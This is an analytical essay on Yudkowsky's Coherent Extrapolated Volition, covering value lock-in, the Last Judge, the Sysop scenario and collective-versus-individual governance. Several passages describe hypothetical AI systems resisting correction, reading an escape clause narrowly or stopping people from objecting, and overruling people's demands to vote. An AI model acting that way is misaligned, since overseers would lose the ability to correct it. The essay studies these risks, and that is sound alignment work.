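People who agree that everyone should get equal weight can still fight over what that means. *A Problem Shared by Many Different Alignment Targets* considers an AI that scores possible futures from each person's point of view, rescales everyone's scores to have the same variance (a measure of spread) and adds them up. Suppose there are a hundred possible futures. Ann likes half of them equally and dislikes the rest equally, while Ben cares about only one. After rescaling, the gap between a future Ann likes and one she dislikes is 2, while the gap between Ben's favourite and any other is about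 10, so Ben can outvote four people like Ann on the one future he cares about.

### Trusting the builders

A group might accept every detail of CEV and still doubt that the programmers will run it. Yudkowsky complained that people were terrified of anyone who claimed to be fair, "as if that were an excuse for not trying". But outsiders cannot tell from the claim alone whether it is honest. A dishonest team could also reject results it disliked and appear legitimate, because the programmers had the right to stop the AI and try another method.

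*What?*, an online discussion about whether an American project should include Chinese people in its CEV, raised the problem of secrecy. One contributor saw including more people mainly as a compromise. Another replied that a small, secret team has no need to compromise, and that a team racing to beat its rivals will not want to include them. It may also lack the time for CEV. Since other secret teams would reason the same way, the discussion also suggested changing the incentives through agreements and surveillance. But inspectors might have to find a few programmers writing code in a few rooms, which is much harder than checking compliance with a nuclear treaty.

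But inspection would not have to be perfect. In the example with equal rivals, secret racing was worth 80 and sharing 70. If inspectors caught one cheat in eight and left it with nothing, secret racing would also be worth 70 on average, and any higher rate of detection would make honesty the better choice. For a rival that valued the shared procedure at only 30, inspectors would have to catch five cheats in eight to remove the reason to race in secret.

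## The third problem: fixing today's moral errors in place

Even if the programmers kept their own morality out of the AI and nobody fought over its goal, an AI that acted on everyone's present values would preserve any moral mistake that nearly everyone shares. Yudkowsky therefore wanted CEV to act on what people would come to think right as well as on what they think now. He called this encapsulating moral growth.

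### The argument from moral history

Many free people once saw slavery as a normal and harmless institution. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that people who were not very old could remember racial segregation, when black Americans rode in the back of the bus, and it chilled him that this was so recent. If so many people could overlook such wrongs, people today are probably overlooking others, and may seem like barbarians to their descendants.

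An AI built to serve the majority opinion of white Americans in 1800 might have preserved slavery for as long as the AI lasted. Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate humanity's volition far enough to reach the "gasp of horrified realization" at some common modern practice. His candidates were making children attend school, caging chimpanzees, being ignorant of elementary physics, buying factory-made tools, and having no sandestins, which are magical servants in Jack Vance's fantasy novels. A programmer could add a rule by hand against caging chimpanzees, which people already campaign against, but not against a wrong that nobody has noticed yet.

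The argument begins with Yudkowsky's claim that moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years. But people who judge history by their own values tend to see it as leading up to themselves, and a committed segregationist would see recent decades as a decline. The argument doesn't depend on general progress, however. It depends only on the fact that large numbers of people have been badly wrong without noticing, as many were about slavery, even though others recognized the wrong, starting with the slaves themselves.

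If an AI made such a mistake permanent, humankind would spend the rest of eternity wishing that the programmers had done something differently. Yudkowsky called this "Singularity Regret". People can repeal a law they regret, but they could not change the goal of a superintelligence that resisted correction. He complained that people who proposed moral principles for AI never asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. The programmers might not be the wisest people alive, and even the wisest might not be wise enough. Humankind might also outgrow a brilliant moral philosophy after a few million years and regret it, even if nobody in the programmers' generation could have found a mistake in it.

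### Finding the objection early

CEV has two protections against this. First, the AI looks for people's future objections before it acts. In Yudkowsky's words, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." Suppose nearly everyone today approves of compulsory schooling, but the AI predicts that after fifty more years of learning and growing up together, 90 per cent of people would consider it cruel. The AI could take that judgment into account immediately instead of waiting fifty years.

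It is less clear what the AI should then do. The original rules made it quick to act on a "no" and slow to act on a "yes". Closing the schools could count as a "no" to a cruel practice or as a "yes" to an enormous change in how children live. Abolishing slavery in 1800 would have raised the same question. This caution works well against new harms, but it may also keep existing ones in place.

The second protection is that the initial dynamic can replace itself. This is meant to correct mistakes in the programmers' method of extrapolation, which is itself meant to correct mistakes in what people value. For instance, if the programmers had defined "knew more" badly, the people in the extrapolation could choose a better definition or a different system, unless the bad definition had already distorted their judgement.

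Looking ahead also creates a technical problem, because the AI strongly shapes the future it is trying to predict. Suppose it predicts that people will regret a practice, and so prevents it. Nobody then engages in the practice, so nobody regrets it, and the AI seems to have lost its reason for preventing it. If it then allows the practice, the regret returns. Yudkowsky was still working out the order in which the AI should answer these questions to avoid this loop.

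### Why he called the escape hatch built in

An AI with ten moral commandments and an eleventh requiring it to change the others if people object has ten reasons to obey the first ten and only one to let anybody change them. It may therefore interpret "object" as narrowly as it can, or stop people from objecting. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid an added clause of this kind. In CEV, the same prediction of people's extrapolated volitions determines both what the AI does and whether it should stop. If those volitions are against having an AI act on them, shutting down is part of the AI's original goal.

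In 2001, as in 2004, Yudkowsky wanted correction to follow from the AI's main goal. He rejected giving the AI a separate top-level goal of letting programmers alter it, which he called "adversarial and exploitative and failure-prone". He wanted the AI's own uncertainty about its supergoals to lead it to accept changes (external reference semantics). The finished design was supposed to recover from errors in its supergoals, in the structure of its goal system and in its underlying philosophy.

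The two designs differ over what can reveal a moral error. In the 2001 design, the AI was looking for Friendliness and could take evidence about it from any source. In 2002 Yudkowsky had his imaginary programmer tell Aileen, very tentatively, to defy a human race that had become entirely selfish. Under CEV, the extrapolated people make the final judgment, so if they approve of something terrible, the error stands unless a human being stops the AI before its final start.

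Building the safeguard into the goal also means that both can fail together. If the AI models people badly, it may choose a harmful policy and, for the same reason, wrongly predict that nobody will object. An added clause requiring a real vote by living people would be clumsier, but it might still work when the predictions were wrong.

### Had anyone else proposed a safeguard?

Yudkowsky claimed that only the Singularity Institute had tried to address this kind of regret. He said he had seen no other proposal that took it into account, "not even a casual guess". At least three earlier texts are evidence against his claim.

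The closest earlier proposal is in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He suggested that people who are unsure how to evaluate possible outcomes could ask the superintelligence to estimate how they would have evaluated them after very long and careful thought, with more memory and better intelligence. It could also help them work out what they really meant by a request, which would reduce the risk of outcomes "that we would disapprove of in retrospect". Coherent extrapolated volition responds to the same worry about regret, and its conditions "knew more" and "thought faster" resemble Bostrom's remedy. Bostrom also warned of a false utopia, one that people might now think desirable but in which they had irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

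However, Bostrom offered the estimate as a service that people could use, not as the AI's goal. He recommended friendliness as the top goal but left its definition open. He then argued that a superintelligence with this goal would keep it, just as a true friend would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. That is reassuring only if the programmers have defined friendliness correctly, because a superintelligence would keep a slightly wrong definition for the same reason. Bostrom cited *Creating Friendly AI* on how to understand friendliness, so he was not writing independently of Yudkowsky. His website describes the online text as slightly revised, so some of the wording may be later than 2003.

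In December 1998, Yudkowsky asked Bostrom what would happen if designers gave a superintelligence the wrong moral system. Yudkowsky imagined people who lived for billions of years but couldn't relieve their own boredom because somebody had defined "human" too rigidly. Bostrom (1998) replied that safeguards could reduce the risk, such as a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule the AI's other laws by democratic decision.

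This is an escape clause, although it is the kind of added clause that Yudkowsky later criticised. It relies on voters to notice the mistake, and in 1800 a majority of those allowed to vote might have kept slavery. But it does not require the AI to predict anyone's opinion correctly.

A third proposal appeared on Yudkowsky's mailing list a year before his paper. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, observed that human values gradually evolve, citing the decline of xenophobia. He expected that an AI rewarded by human happiness would keep following people's values as they changed. It might even speed up the change, because it would learn that tolerant people are happier and so promote tolerance. Hibbard's proposal allowed for moral growth, but it had no remedy if happiness was the wrong thing to pursue.

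Yudkowsky's claim is therefore wrong as he stated it, and he had taken part in one of the exchanges that contradict it. It is still true, more narrowly, that none of these three proposals would let people's considered wishes replace the whole procedure by which the AI chooses its goals, whereas CEV would.

### Should the past have a veto over the future?

Yudkowsky saw a difficulty with looking at the predicted outcome before letting the AI act, though this seems a sensible precaution since the extrapolation might go wrong. He explained the difficulty by imagining Americans of 1800 faced with the America of 2000.

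In Yudkowsky's example, the abolitionists might be glad to learn that slavery had ended. Other white Americans would be horrified that federal law had imposed on every state the opinion of a few that black people were people, instead of letting the whites in each state vote on it. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. Yudkowsky also asked readers to picture somebody from 1800 watching *The Matrix* or the dancers on MTV. He found the characters in 1950s films stranger than most extraterrestrials in recent ones.

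If Americans in 1800 could have vetoed the world of 2000, they might have done so, and slavery might have continued. Yudkowsky concluded that something about the future after superintelligence is guaranteed to horrify people today "because things will get better".

But people would also be horrified if things got worse. Yudkowsky suggested that future people might abandon private property, move everyone's mind into a computer whether they liked it or not, or make rape legal. A reader can imagine coming to accept the first, but the last is very hard to see as anything other than a catastrophe. A reader who rejects it does not seem to be making the same mistake as the people of 1800. If good and bad futures both contain something horrifying, people cannot tell which kind they are looking at from their horror alone, and would have to examine what horrifies them and why.

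### The Last Judge

One possible safeguard is the Last Judge, a person the programmers would choose for tolerance and broad-mindedness. She could only approve or veto the predicted outcome, so she could prevent a disaster but not redesign the future to suit herself.

As a made-up example, suppose that 80 of 100 possible outcomes are good and 20 are bad. The judge rejects 19 of the bad outcomes, but she also rejects 48 of the good ones because they are so strange. Of the 33 outcomes she approves, 32 are good, so her approval raises the chance that an outcome is good from 80 to 97 per cent. But 48 of the 67 outcomes she rejects (72 per cent) are also good.

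A more broad-minded judge might reject only 16 of the good outcomes and 14 of the bad ones. She approves 70 outcomes, and 64 of them (91 per cent) are good. She rejects far fewer good outcomes than the stricter judge, but approves six bad ones instead of one. The stricter judge is better if the programmers can safely try again after a rejection, because a bad outcome may be permanent. But if somebody else is about to finish a dangerous AI, rejecting a good outcome may mean losing everything.

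Neither judge offers much protection against Bostrom's false utopia, because it looks desirable to people today despite being bad. The America of 2000 is the opposite case, an improvement that would have looked bad to people in 1800.

Yudkowsky gave an example of how hard the judge's task could be. In it, the people of the future let infants follow their own undeveloped wishes instead of growing into human adults. The judge sees the weeping parents and reads the wise philosophical arguments for the policy, then has to decide whether to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen, but he thought that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right.

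He also disliked the idea of doing without a check. He accepted that CEV could in theory do arbitrarily awful things if extrapolation did not bring out the best in people. He mocked those who humbly admit they might be mistaken and then carry on with their plans instead of devising safeguards and ways to recover.

His general rule was to trust no process, piece of information or moral principle until you have seen it work better than you do. He added that parts you can trust separately may not be safe to trust together. The standard is realistic because it compares the AI with its programmers rather than with perfection. It is easy enough to apply to technical work. The programmers could hide a hundred faults in copies of the design, and if they found 60 while the AI found 95, they would have a reason to rely on the AI's checking.

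There is no list of known faults in moral judgement. If the AI concludes that keeping chimpanzees in cages is a crime and the programmers disagree, either side could be wrong. The programmers might test the AI by giving it a model of the people of 1800 and seeing whether it predicts that those people would come to reject slavery. Success would be encouraging, but it would show only that the AI can get from the opinions of 1800 to today's. The programmers also want to know whether it can improve on today's opinions.

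Yudkowsky left the matter open because he had not finished his theory of Friendly AI. He thought, without being sure, that the theory would determine how much verification was enough and whether it had to include a Last Judge. He said the problem deserved its own essay, which he might not have time to write. Arbital later presented CEV as something to do with a very advanced AI only "if you're extremely confident" of being able to align it on complicated targets. That condition concerns programmers' confidence in their technical skill, and they would still have to decide whether anyone should look at the outcome first.

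### Moral growth or mere change

All of this assumes that the AI can tell improvements in people's values from other changes. The LessWrong post *Value evolution* gives a reason to doubt that it can. It suggests that if the American Civil War had come fifteen years later, labour-saving farm machines would have made slavery unprofitable, and Southerners would have given it up on their own, believing they had realised it was wrong. Nobody can test this, but if moral opinions often follow economic interests, an AI that predicts future moral opinions may be predicting little more than what will be profitable.

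Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict what people would think after changes that they themselves regard as improvements, not simply to forecast what they will think. The standard therefore has to start from their present judgement of what is wiser. In his image, the extrapolation must climb the mountain of a person's volition "from the foothills of your current self". Nothing can lift it straight to the top, so each step has to start from the previous version's idea of wisdom.

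A teacher who believes in compulsory schooling might come to oppose it in either of two futures. In one, she learns how her former pupils feel about their schooldays and changes her mind. In the other, cheap teaching machines put the schools out of business, and after a few years she finds that she disapproves of schools as everybody else does. If someone described both futures to her today, she would probably call the first learning and the second going along with the crowd. The AI could use her distinction and count only the first. Yudkowsky hoped that there was "light within me that I do not realize, but would acknowledge if shown", and this is roughly how an AI would look for it.

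Extrapolation can free people from moral errors that conflict with their other standards, but it may only refine an error that has become one of those standards. A slave owner in 1800 might think that black people cannot manage their own lives, a belief he would lose if he knew more. Another might want to be just but invent excuses for slavery because it makes him rich. He would stop making excuses if he were more the person he wished he were. A third might sincerely believe that a wise man upholds a natural order of races, and he would hold to this whatever facts he learned. Because the AI starts from his idea of wisdom, each wiser version of him may be more devoted to that order than the last.

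CEV would have had another protection in 1800, because it counts everyone. Slaves would have objected strongly to slavery, and a strong objection can block a great deal. But that protection depends on whom the programmers include, and programmers in 1800 might have left out slaves. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed to include all living humans and to let their extrapolated volitions decide whether to add chimpanzees. So if keeping chimpanzees in cages is one of today's great crimes, CEV would have to identify it from human volitions alone.

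Another way to separate growth from change is to fix the standard in advance. *Bounded Morality* (2026) defines moral progress as doing better at a fixed moral objective with the same resources, and does not assume that there is one correct morality. If the objective were to reduce suffering, for example, a society that prevented more suffering with the same resources would have made progress. This definition is clear and often useful, but it is less helpful when the objective itself may be mistaken, as it was for people who wanted to reduce suffering but did not count the suffering of slaves.

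*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, draws a hopeful comparison with aircraft design. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because their designers were aiming at flight. People who deliberately aim at a very good future may likewise reach one, even if such futures are a small fraction of those possible. But an aircraft designer finds out quickly whether the machine flies, while people who revise their morality can usually judge the result only by the revised morality.

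### When an AI keeps people as they were

Yudkowsky worried about an AI that refuses to change its goal. Recent work describes a slower kind of value lock-in, in which the AI does keep changing but people change less because of it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and updates it at a rate λ. The user's values drift towards that estimate with strength α, and towards the values that best suit present conditions with strength w. If those best-suited values move steadily at speed v, a single user ends up behind them by

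lag = (α + λ) / (λw) × v.

With the paper's default settings (α and λ both 0.1, w 0.05 and v 0.002), the lag is 0.08, compared with 0.04 for someone the assistant does not influence. If α, the assistant's influence, rises to 0.5, the lag triples to 0.24. It falls back to 0.08 if the assistant also learns five times as fast. Any fixed amount of influence therefore adds some lag, but it adds much less when the assistant learns quickly.

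Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden, extreme shift in conditions. People under weak influence fell far behind at first but soon recovered. Those under strong influence stayed stuck, and kept using their assistants because the assistants still agreed with them. These results come from a mathematical model, not observations of real users. The model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values, so it was bound to produce some delay. It is useful for showing how large the delay could become and what would shorten it.

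CEV would estimate where people's values are going, so its influence might pull them forwards instead of back, which could be just as dangerous. People who learned what the AI expected them to believe might adopt that belief out of deference, making the prediction come true whether or not the belief was wise. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's guess that CEV should not argue with people or show them its reasoning.

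The model also cannot distinguish moral growth from other change, because anyone who adapts to new conditions does well in it. If conditions came to reward cruelty, people who stayed kind would count as poorly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this. They make no claim about which values are right and accept that resisting some social changes may be morally necessary.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that faster updating is not enough, because an AI that keeps learning new preferences still treats people's values as a target to optimise. It argues that people and AI should also be able to revise the whole framework in which they understand those values. CEV partly allows this, since extrapolated humankind could discard extrapolation and choose a legislature instead. But that revision would take place inside a prediction, before anybody had lived with the results.

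The system chosen to replace CEV might also be the last revision. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into CEV itself because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. But he guessed that the replacement would contain one, and that humankind might dare to bind every later system to it forever, even if people changed their minds, to rule out the very worst futures. Any mistake in those rights would then be permanent, and people would be bound by it because of a choice their ancestors were predicted to make.

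## From each person's volition to humankind's

In 2001, Yudkowsky assumed goal content that left as much as possible to each individual, which he called volition-based Friendliness. Under it, the AI should not cause anyone involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to do something about them if it sees them happening. It should also try to fulfil the requests of people and other sentient beings.

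Respecting each person's volition avoids some difficult moral questions by leaving them to the people they concern. The AI does not have to decide whether life is better than death, for example. Nobody should interfere with someone who chooses to live, and Yudkowsky thought that "in all probability" the same was true of someone who chooses to die. Death would then be wrong only when the person did not want it. He suspected that individual volition might be the only part of Friendliness that mattered, but he could not be sure, so he wanted the AI to understand everything else that contributes to human ethics.

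### An operating system for matter

A superintelligence could enforce this content everywhere. In what Yudkowsky called the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator who runs a shared computer, it would act as the operating system for all the matter in human space. An ordinary operating system stops one program from writing to another's memory. The Sysop would give each person a region of their own and make violating it without consent as impossible as violating the conservation of momentum. People could do anything they liked with their own matter, but anyone who tried to turn theirs into a laser aimed at another person's house would get an "illegal operation" error.

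Yudkowsky sketched some of the rules. Everyone alive could stay on Earth or take a six-billionth share of the Solar System and live as software. Because software minds could make so many copies of themselves within seconds that all were left poor, anyone creating a new citizen might first have to give it enough computing power to live on.

The scenario draws heavily on *Diaspora*, Greg Egan's novel about a future in which most people are software and live in communities called polises. Yudkowsky thought most of the book was wrong, but one passage had affected his whole train of thought about the Singularity. In that passage, a new mind becomes a citizen once it is self-aware, and nobody can then intervene in it without its consent. A citizen who goes mad may spend tens of thousands of years in pain, too damaged to authorise help or even to choose extinction, which Egan's narrator calls the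 price of autonomy.

Yudkowsky reprinted the passage with questions in brackets. He asked how the polis defines self-awareness and consent, and whether the citizen had seen the madness coming and could have authorised help in advance. In 2001 Yudkowsky treated such questions as the fine detail of Friendliness content.

### Why one Sysop instead of many polises

Egan's polises are independent of one another, and Yudkowsky saw two dangers in that. If defence is stronger than attack, the rulers of one polis could create trillions of minds and torture them in what he called a "hell polis", and nobody outside could break in to stop it. If attack is stronger than defence, a single aggressor could destroy everyone not already protected by a superintelligence. He compared adding new AIs to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If one new AI in a hundred is an aggressor, the chance of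 meeting at least one is 63 per cent after a hundred AIs and over 99 per cent after five hundred.

Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, defended the Sysop on similar grounds in August 2001. He disliked the prospect of constantly protecting himself from everyone who could not be trusted with nanotechnology and AI, and he asked what the stable state would be "if not Sysop or total death".

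Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to become a Sysop if that would protect people best, and to choose another arrangement if he had the facts wrong. He did not want programmers to build a Sysop deliberately, and in December 2001 he called it "a *prediction*, not a *decision*". In March 2001, Jim Fehlinger had asked whether a person could leave the Sysop permanently, alone or with a friend, and whether everybody could leave by unanimous agreement. Yudkowsky replied that if the arrangement broke down badly enough, the AI would stop being a Sysop and people could leave. He did not say whether they could leave a Sysop that was working properly. The hell polis is a reason to refuse, since someone who left could create victims out of reach of help.

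In June 2002, Eugen Leitl objected on the Extropians mailing list that absolute control and absolute enforcement were "intrinsically evil", whatever the nature of the deity in charge. Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were intrinsically evil too. He saw no moral difference between giving a gunman an error message and threatening him with life in prison, except that the error message works better and involves no retribution. But he called changing people's plans inside their heads "entirely evil".

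The Sysop's rules are like the laws of physics in being unbreakable, but unlike gravity, they depend on someone's definition of harm and consent. If a court defines consent badly, people can defy it, campaign against it or change the law. Under a Sysop with a bad definition, they would have none of these options unless the Sysop recognized the mistake itself. Yudkowsky had already stopped discussing the scenario by then, because people kept confusing it with the basic principles of Friendly AI.

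### The one-way argument

In 2004, Yudkowsky still thought that a system based on individual volition might make sense as the place where humanity ended up. He now argued that the programmers must not start there. His argument has five premises:

1. A process that follows individual volitions needs rules that no single volition provides. They must settle who counts as an individual, where one person's control ends and how people may affect one another.
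2. The programmers have to write the first version of these rules, and they may make mistakes.
3. If each volition governs only its own person's affairs, individual volitions cannot rewrite the rules that divide them. Any mistake in those rules is therefore permanent.
4. If everyone's volitions produce a single decision, that decision can change any rule. It can also replace the whole process with an individual one.
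5. People who do not know which arrangement is best should start with one that they can leave.

The programmers should therefore start with a collective process, even if an individual one would be better in the end. Yudkowsky called the move from collective to individual a "one-way hatch". He said he would have advocated starting with individuals if the only possible move had been from individual to collective.

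The rule about new citizens is one place where the programmers could make a permanent mistake. If they set the required computing power too low, people could create endless generations of minds that barely had enough to think with. If they set it too high, hardly anyone could have a child. Under an individual process, later generations could not correct the figure.

A defender of individual volition could try to avoid the third premise by letting people change the rules unanimously, as Fehlinger had suggested. But unanimity is nearly impossible in a large population. If each of six billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about one in 400. A lower threshold, such as 90 per cent, would make change possible, but the process would then be partly collective, because 90 per cent of people could impose new rules on the rest. The third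 premise therefore still holds, but it allows a compromise that Yudkowsky did not discuss, in which the programmers could start with individual control and let a very large majority amend it.

### The infant who does not want to grow up

Infants were Yudkowsky's main example of how an individual process could go wrong. Parents expect a six-month-old to become a human adult, and her genes steer her that way, but he pointed out that she has no such expectation herself. An AI that extrapolated only her present wishes might give her more and more of what a six-month-old wants, and she could become enormously powerful without ever becoming recognisably human.

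An infant could grow up in many ways, so an AI working out what she would want as an adult would need a reason to choose the human way. An adult can supply such a reason because she has some idea of what would make her wiser, but an infant has no such idea, so the reason must come from other people. A process that extrapolated each person's volition separately would ignore those people unless something in the infant's own volition pointed to them.

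Yudkowsky raised the same worry about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might no longer be complex enough to want what others would call a rescue. His bracketed question about Egan's mad citizen suggests an answer for some of them, since a healthy adult could authorise treatment in advance. An infant or someone whose brain was damaged at birth could not have done so.

Yudkowsky did not claim to know the right policy for infants. A later civilisation might let them develop in their own way, since far stranger minds might exist by then. Or it might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require everyone outside it to grow into it, so that a six-year-old would have to reach eighteen before choosing how to develop from there. He thought that diverting infants from becoming human was "following philosophy off a cliff", but if most extrapolated volitions disagreed with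 him, they could correct him. A process that acted on each person's volition separately would instead settle the question before anyone had considered it.

The example is strong because it does not require anyone to be selfish or stupid. Raising a child means changing her in many ways without her consent, so a rule against ever changing people without their consent needs an exception for parents, and someone has to decide how far that exception extends.

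### Christian Rovner's objection

When Yudkowsky announced the essay, he joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the entire human species was okay with it. The collective part of the proposal drew objections on his mailing list, SL4. In November 2005 one subscriber called it "the real stumbling block", and another attributed the hostility to a knee-jerk reaction among "devoted individualists".

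Christian Rovner gave a better reason for it in an exchange that Yudkowsky printed in the 2004 paper. Two passages had disturbed Rovner. In one, Yudkowsky imagined discovering that he belonged to the 5 per cent of people whose philosophies led to pure libertarianism, and that he had thrown away his one chance to free humanity. Yudkowsky wrote "the hell with it", since this outcome was still better than being dead. In the other, a selfish 80 per cent of humanity took away the votes of the other 20 per cent.

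Yudkowsky answered that Rovner believed some rights were inalienable whatever anyone else thought, but that an AI could learn of such rights only by asking people like Rovner. He said that if most of extrapolated humanity did not recognise a right, the majority might win. Rovner did not see how the second point followed from the first. Yudkowsky asked whether he would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner replied, "Not over me, but over themselves."

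This is a serious objection because a majority that overrules a minority decides how other people will live, while a minority that asks to be left alone does not. People also want rights mainly as protection against majorities, so a right that a majority can abolish fails when they need it most. Better knowledge does not remove the problem, because someone may accept that billions of wiser people disagree with her about how she should live and still think the decision is hers.

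Yudkowsky replied that a rule giving everyone power over themselves is itself an individual process, and that programmers who installed it would be choosing libertarianism for all of humanity. When Rovner said that he did not impose his libertarianism on others, Yudkowsky asked him to go one step further and not impose it on humankind. Rovner thought he understood but still felt uncomfortable with the idea.

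Yudkowsky had once been a "protected memory" libertarian, opposed to even the smallest touch without consent. He now thought that eliminating all effects people had not consented to would also remove a good part of human nature that he valued. He conceded that if libertarianism was correct, he was wrong to design a process that allowed coercion, and that the one-way argument did not change this. He defended the design only as moral caution by someone who was unsure.

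His reply is a good argument against a programmer who wants to settle the matter permanently, but it does not answer Rovner's complaint about coercion. If extrapolated humanity overrules someone about her own life, it has coerced her even if the programmers were neutral. The best answer to Rovner is the case of infants, because "over themselves" does not specify who is able to choose or which effects on other people count.

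*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* later made a more general version of the objection. An AI that does what a group wants must form preferences about each member, such as someone called Steve. A clever AI could find ways around most constraints on its behaviour, so what matters most to Steve is what it wants for him. According to the post, he has good reason to oppose the project unless he has meaningful influence over those preferences, and any AI that takes its goal from a group denies him this influence. Under Yudkowsky's equal vote, for example, Steve would have only one vote among billions on decisions about his own life.

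### The selfish majority

The second passage that disturbed Rovner is harder to defend. Yudkowsky thought that if 80 per cent of extrapolated volitions were selfish, they might vote to rewrite the process to include only themselves. They might also make sure that the other 20 per cent grew up selfish, and either step would leave no objectors with a vote.

Yudkowsky feared a rule that would let anyone with computing power create innocent minds and torture them, which is a hell polis on a smaller scale. The Sysop of 2001 would have prevented the torture however many people approved of it. In 2004 he started with a collective decision instead, giving up this guarantee in exchange for the chance to correct bad rules.

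Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the first process, because that would impose his own list on everyone, and he expected to get some of it wrong. Extra clauses would also add complexity and might forbid something that made more sense than he realised. He accepted that, for every genuine right, people would later say he should never have left it to a vote.

So the only remedy left was to refuse to proceed, through the off switch or a Last Judge. "Either humanity has the power of determination, or the programmers do," Yudkowsky wrote. He also said that he would refuse to help with some things even if people coherently wanted them, and he thought it proper for a CEV to refuse too, though nothing in the design ensures that it would.

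Yudkowsky's refusal is more convincing for some rights than for others. A right to own property may look foolish in a thousand years, and a programmer who makes it permanent takes a large risk. A rule that no majority may remove anyone's vote is easier to defend, because it keeps later correction possible, and his whole case for a collective start depends on that. He could fairly object that this rule also requires the programmers to decide who has a vote, but they have to decide that anyway when they choose whose volitions to extrapolate.

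### Would a majority give up its power?

The fourth premise of the one-way argument is that a collective process can turn into an individual one. Yudkowsky gave CEV the power to replace its own code, but this means only that the software would allow the change. People would also have to want it, and those with the most votes would need protection least.

Members of a majority might prefer individual control to majority rule if they expected to lose sometimes. Suppose that on each question the majority gains 1 by imposing its view and everyone else loses 3 by submitting, while everyone gets 0 if people leave each other alone. A woman who expects to be in the majority 60 per cent of the time can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, from each question, so she should vote for individual control. If she expects to win more than 75 per cent of the time, she does better by keeping majority rule. A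 member of a bloc that always wins gains 1 on every question and has no selfish reason to give up power.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* imagines that 51 per cent of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. If the AI always chooses the option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, it will hurt the minority. In ordinary politics such a majority might hold back for fear of civil war, but the post points out that a powerful AI removes that risk. Settling the vote by chance would force the majority to negotiate, but it would also reward spiteful people, as the random dictator example showed.

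This case does not fit the 2004 proposal exactly. Under Yudkowsky's original rules, a mild preference held by 51 per cent of people would not have counted as coherent if it met fierce opposition. But after he made those rules optional, a determined 80 per cent might be enough to rewrite everything.

Extrapolation might make the majority kinder, as Yudkowsky hoped, so that they would give up power because they thought it right. But it might also remove one reason real voters accept limits on majorities, which is that they do not know who will be outvoted next. If the AI can predict everyone's considered views, the extrapolated voters may know exactly who will win.

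The collective process can also make a mistake permanent, because a majority that excludes everyone else can lock in its own error. This risk of a permanent mistake is a good reason not to trust the programmers' first set of rules forever. But it supports starting with a collective process only if one thinks extrapolated humankind is less likely than the programmers to make such a mistake. Yudkowsky hoped this was true, but he based that hope only on intuition.

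### When people could vote for themselves

At first, the AI relies on its predictions of people's volitions, and no living person votes. Yudkowsky expected this to change without a special provision. A person's present decisions already carry some weight in the extrapolation, but they are outweighed when her future self would predictably be horrified by them. As she learns more and grows wiser, her decisions will conflict with her volition less often, until her direct vote can determine her volition.

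Suppose a community votes on a hundred matters and its members would later regret thirty of the results. An AI following their volitions might overrule them on those thirty. If the members learn enough that they would regret only one, the AI's decisions will nearly always match their votes. Yudkowsky thinks direct voting is a bad idea now only because people's decisions conflict so much with their volitions.

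This partly answers Hibbard, who wanted continuing interaction between humanity and a superintelligence instead of a collective volition worked out in advance. Yudkowsky's scheme includes such interaction, but at first people take part mainly by growing up. He thought people who disagreed with the AI should keep their own opinions, because they needed practice making decisions before they could vote.

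Direct voting would not protect Rovner's minority, since living people can outvote a minority as easily as predicted people can. It also leaves the AI to judge when people are ready to vote. If the AI wrongly predicts that they would regret governing themselves, it may overrule their demand for a vote as it would other decisions it expects them to regret. People could then become wise enough to vote but be unable to convince the AI of it.
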